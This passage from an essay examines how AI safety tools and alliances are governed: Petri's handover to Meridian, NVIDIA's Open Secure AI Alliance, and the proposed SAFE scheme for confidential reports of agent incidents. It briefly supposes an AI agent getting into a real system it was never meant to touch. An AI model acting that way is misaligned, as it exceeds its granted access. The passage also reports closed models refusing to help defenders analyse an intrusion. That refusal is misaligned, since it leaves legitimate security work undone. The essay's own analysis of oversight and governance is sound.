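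**Fork.** The multi-agent extension shows that outsiders can build on Petri, which is partial evidence that they could fork it. A proper test would be for another group to repeat the January comparison with the same seeds, auditors and judges, and see whether the ranking held. The group would have to do this soon, because companies withdraw old models, and nobody can repeat the comparison once an auditor model is unavailable.

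Anthropic likened the handover to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software. The comparison makes the Petri handover look better than it should. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol*, the protocol went to a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with Block and OpenAI, a direct competitor. By contrast, Anthropic named no competitor with a say at Meridian.

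Anthropic has dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, since it no longer develops the test it uses to compare itself with its rivals. Outsiders must still take the neutrality of the new owner, Meridian, mostly on trust. Meridian could settle much of this question by publishing one page that names its directors, its funders and their shares, and everyone who can change the seeds or publish a release.

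### An alliance that started without a charter

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, to develop open tools for protecting software and AI agents, which are systems that can act without waiting for a person. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* bases its argument on a recent attack on Hugging Face. Closed AI models had refused to help analyse the intrusion because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model, running on its own machines, to go through more than 17,000 actions.

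The alliance grew quickly. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) named 37 partners on launch day, including the foundation itself. By October NVIDIA's list had 122 names, among them Amazon, Microsoft, Cisco, Mistral and Palantir. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were missing. Meta's absence is slightly surprising, because it had joined NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation in signing an open letter in favour of open weights a week before the launch.

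A company can have more influence than one member in 122, because some members own others. Microsoft owns GitHub, IBM owns Red Hat, and NVIDIA will own Hugging Face if the purchase goes through. If each member had one vote, each of these three owners would control two. Google isn't a member, but in 2025 it agreed to buy Wiz, which is.

An outsider also can't tell much from the length of the list about who makes the decisions. A board of nine could run the whole alliance, and NVIDIA published no charter at launch that ruled this out.

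On September 2 NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which promised "neutral governance", according to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*. That day the alliance's website, Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, had a link for enrolling members but no charter, board or voting rules. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* reports no voting rules either. The foundation may have published them since, as it has for other projects. A document like OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) would count as proof of the promised governance. That charter puts a governing board in charge, requires a separate charter for each technical group, and lets anyone take part in the technical work, member or not.

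The alliance's defenders would answer that working code and willing members should come first. The Linux Foundation praised NVIDIA at the launch for offering "working code, and not just thoughts about the need for safety". This argument has some merit, since ROOST also began with few rules, and drafting a charter for an alliance that nobody has joined wastes legal work.

Later events partly support the defence. NVIDIA released NOOA, a framework meant to make agents easier to test and audit, and anyone can use it without knowing how the alliance votes. The alliance's membership more than tripled. NVIDIA also gave up the role of host after 37 days, so anyone who expected it to keep control was wrong about that.

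The other contributions are weaker evidence. Hugging Face had offered Safetensors, its safe format for storing weights, to the PyTorch Foundation, which has its own rules. SpaceXAI published a coding agent but only planned to release the weights of its Grok models. The growth in membership shows that companies wanted to join, but not that they accepted rules they hadn't seen. Some members also began shaping the alliance's work long before anyone settled who could vote on it. Eight days after the launch, contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members published a draft that would ask companies to share their most embarrassing failures.

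### SAFE and confidential reports

The draft proposes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) and THE Journal describe how it might work. Suppose a company's agent gets into a real system it was never meant to touch.

1. The company keeps the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its actions, the versions of the model and safeguards, the credentials it used and a timeline.
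2. It reports the incident to SAFE in confidence and tells the people affected. Cybersecurity Dive gives 72 hours as the limit for telling customers.
3. Reviewers examine everything around the model as well as the model itself. They might ask, for instance, whether a cloud provider had undone a protection that the company was relying on.
4. SAFE publishes a general remedy, such as a reusable test or advice to block an agent's network access by default.

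The scheme gives up openness to get more candid reports. An engineer who expects a report to appear in the newspaper will write less, and the company's lawyers will shorten it further. Near misses are especially easy to leave unreported because nobody outside the company knows they happened.

The Linux Foundation's model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and air traffic controllers have sent it confidential reports since the 1970s. NASA removes the names and puts many of the reports in a public database. The system works partly because NASA neither employs nor licenses the pilots. The US aviation regulator also waives certain penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

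SAFE would lack some of these advantages. Companies would file the reports, and their competitors might be among those who learn from them. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both members, sell security products and could profit from knowing where a rival's product had failed. SAFE also has no regulator that could offer leniency. Removing names would protect companies less than it protects pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few members train large models, so even an anonymous account of such a model's failure might reveal its maker.

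According to the Linux Foundation, the draft recommends independent governance, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings, and equal treatment of open and closed systems. These are good aims, but they remain promises until somebody names the people who may read the raw reports and explains how to remove those readers from their role.

It's also unclear what would happen to a member that hid an incident. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records, but the Linux Foundation says the scheme doesn't focus on blame or enforcement. Companies that want to learn may comply with a duty that nobody enforces, but they probably won't report the incidents they most want to hide.

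Outsiders could judge a confidential scheme without reading the reports if SAFE published a few figures every quarter:

- how many reports came in, and how many were near misses
- how often the people affected heard in time
- which remedies followed, and how many members had adopted them

If 122 members filed only five reports in a year, either their agents would have behaved unusually well or the members would be underreporting. SAFE could also put a hash of every report in a transparency log for an independent auditor to check.

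The argument for putting code first doesn't hold for SAFE. If the members dislike how NVIDIA runs NOOA, they can copy the code and write better rules afterwards, but a company can't take back a confidential report after discovering who was allowed to read it. SAFE therefore needs its access rules, voting rules and penalty for a leak before the first report arrives.

For the alliance as a whole, the access check is partly met. The Linux Foundation runs the website and the draft has its own GitHub account, but the site doesn't say who controls either. Licences have to be checked tool by tool. Without a list of seats, nobody can tell whether one employer has a majority, and it's unclear who would judge a complaint about conduct. Changes to the SAFE draft and comments on it are public, but the incident reports would be closed by design. NVIDIA published the members' names, but the website doesn't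 show fees or each member's share of the budget. Other people could continue the open tools from a copy, but a fork of SAFE would start with an empty archive because the reports would stay with the old host.

### Four arrangements side by side

ROOST does best on the employer check, since no company employs a majority of its board or design committee. Promptfoo fails that check because OpenAI owns it, although this ownership also makes it clear who funds the project.

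In the table, "partly" means that some of the proof exists, and "untested" means that the licence allows a fork but nobody is known to have tried one.

| Arrangement | Access | Licence | Charter | Employers | Conduct | Logs | Money | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | Unanswered | Partly | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered | Partly | Unanswered | Partly |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Partly | Varies by tool | Not public on September 2 | Unanswered | Unanswered | Partly | Names only | Untested; impossible for SAFE's reports |
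| ROOST | Partly | Partly | Partly | Shown | Unanswered | Partly | Shares not public | Untested |
| Promptfoo | Partly | Partly | Unanswered | Fails | Unanswered | Partly | Shown | Untested |
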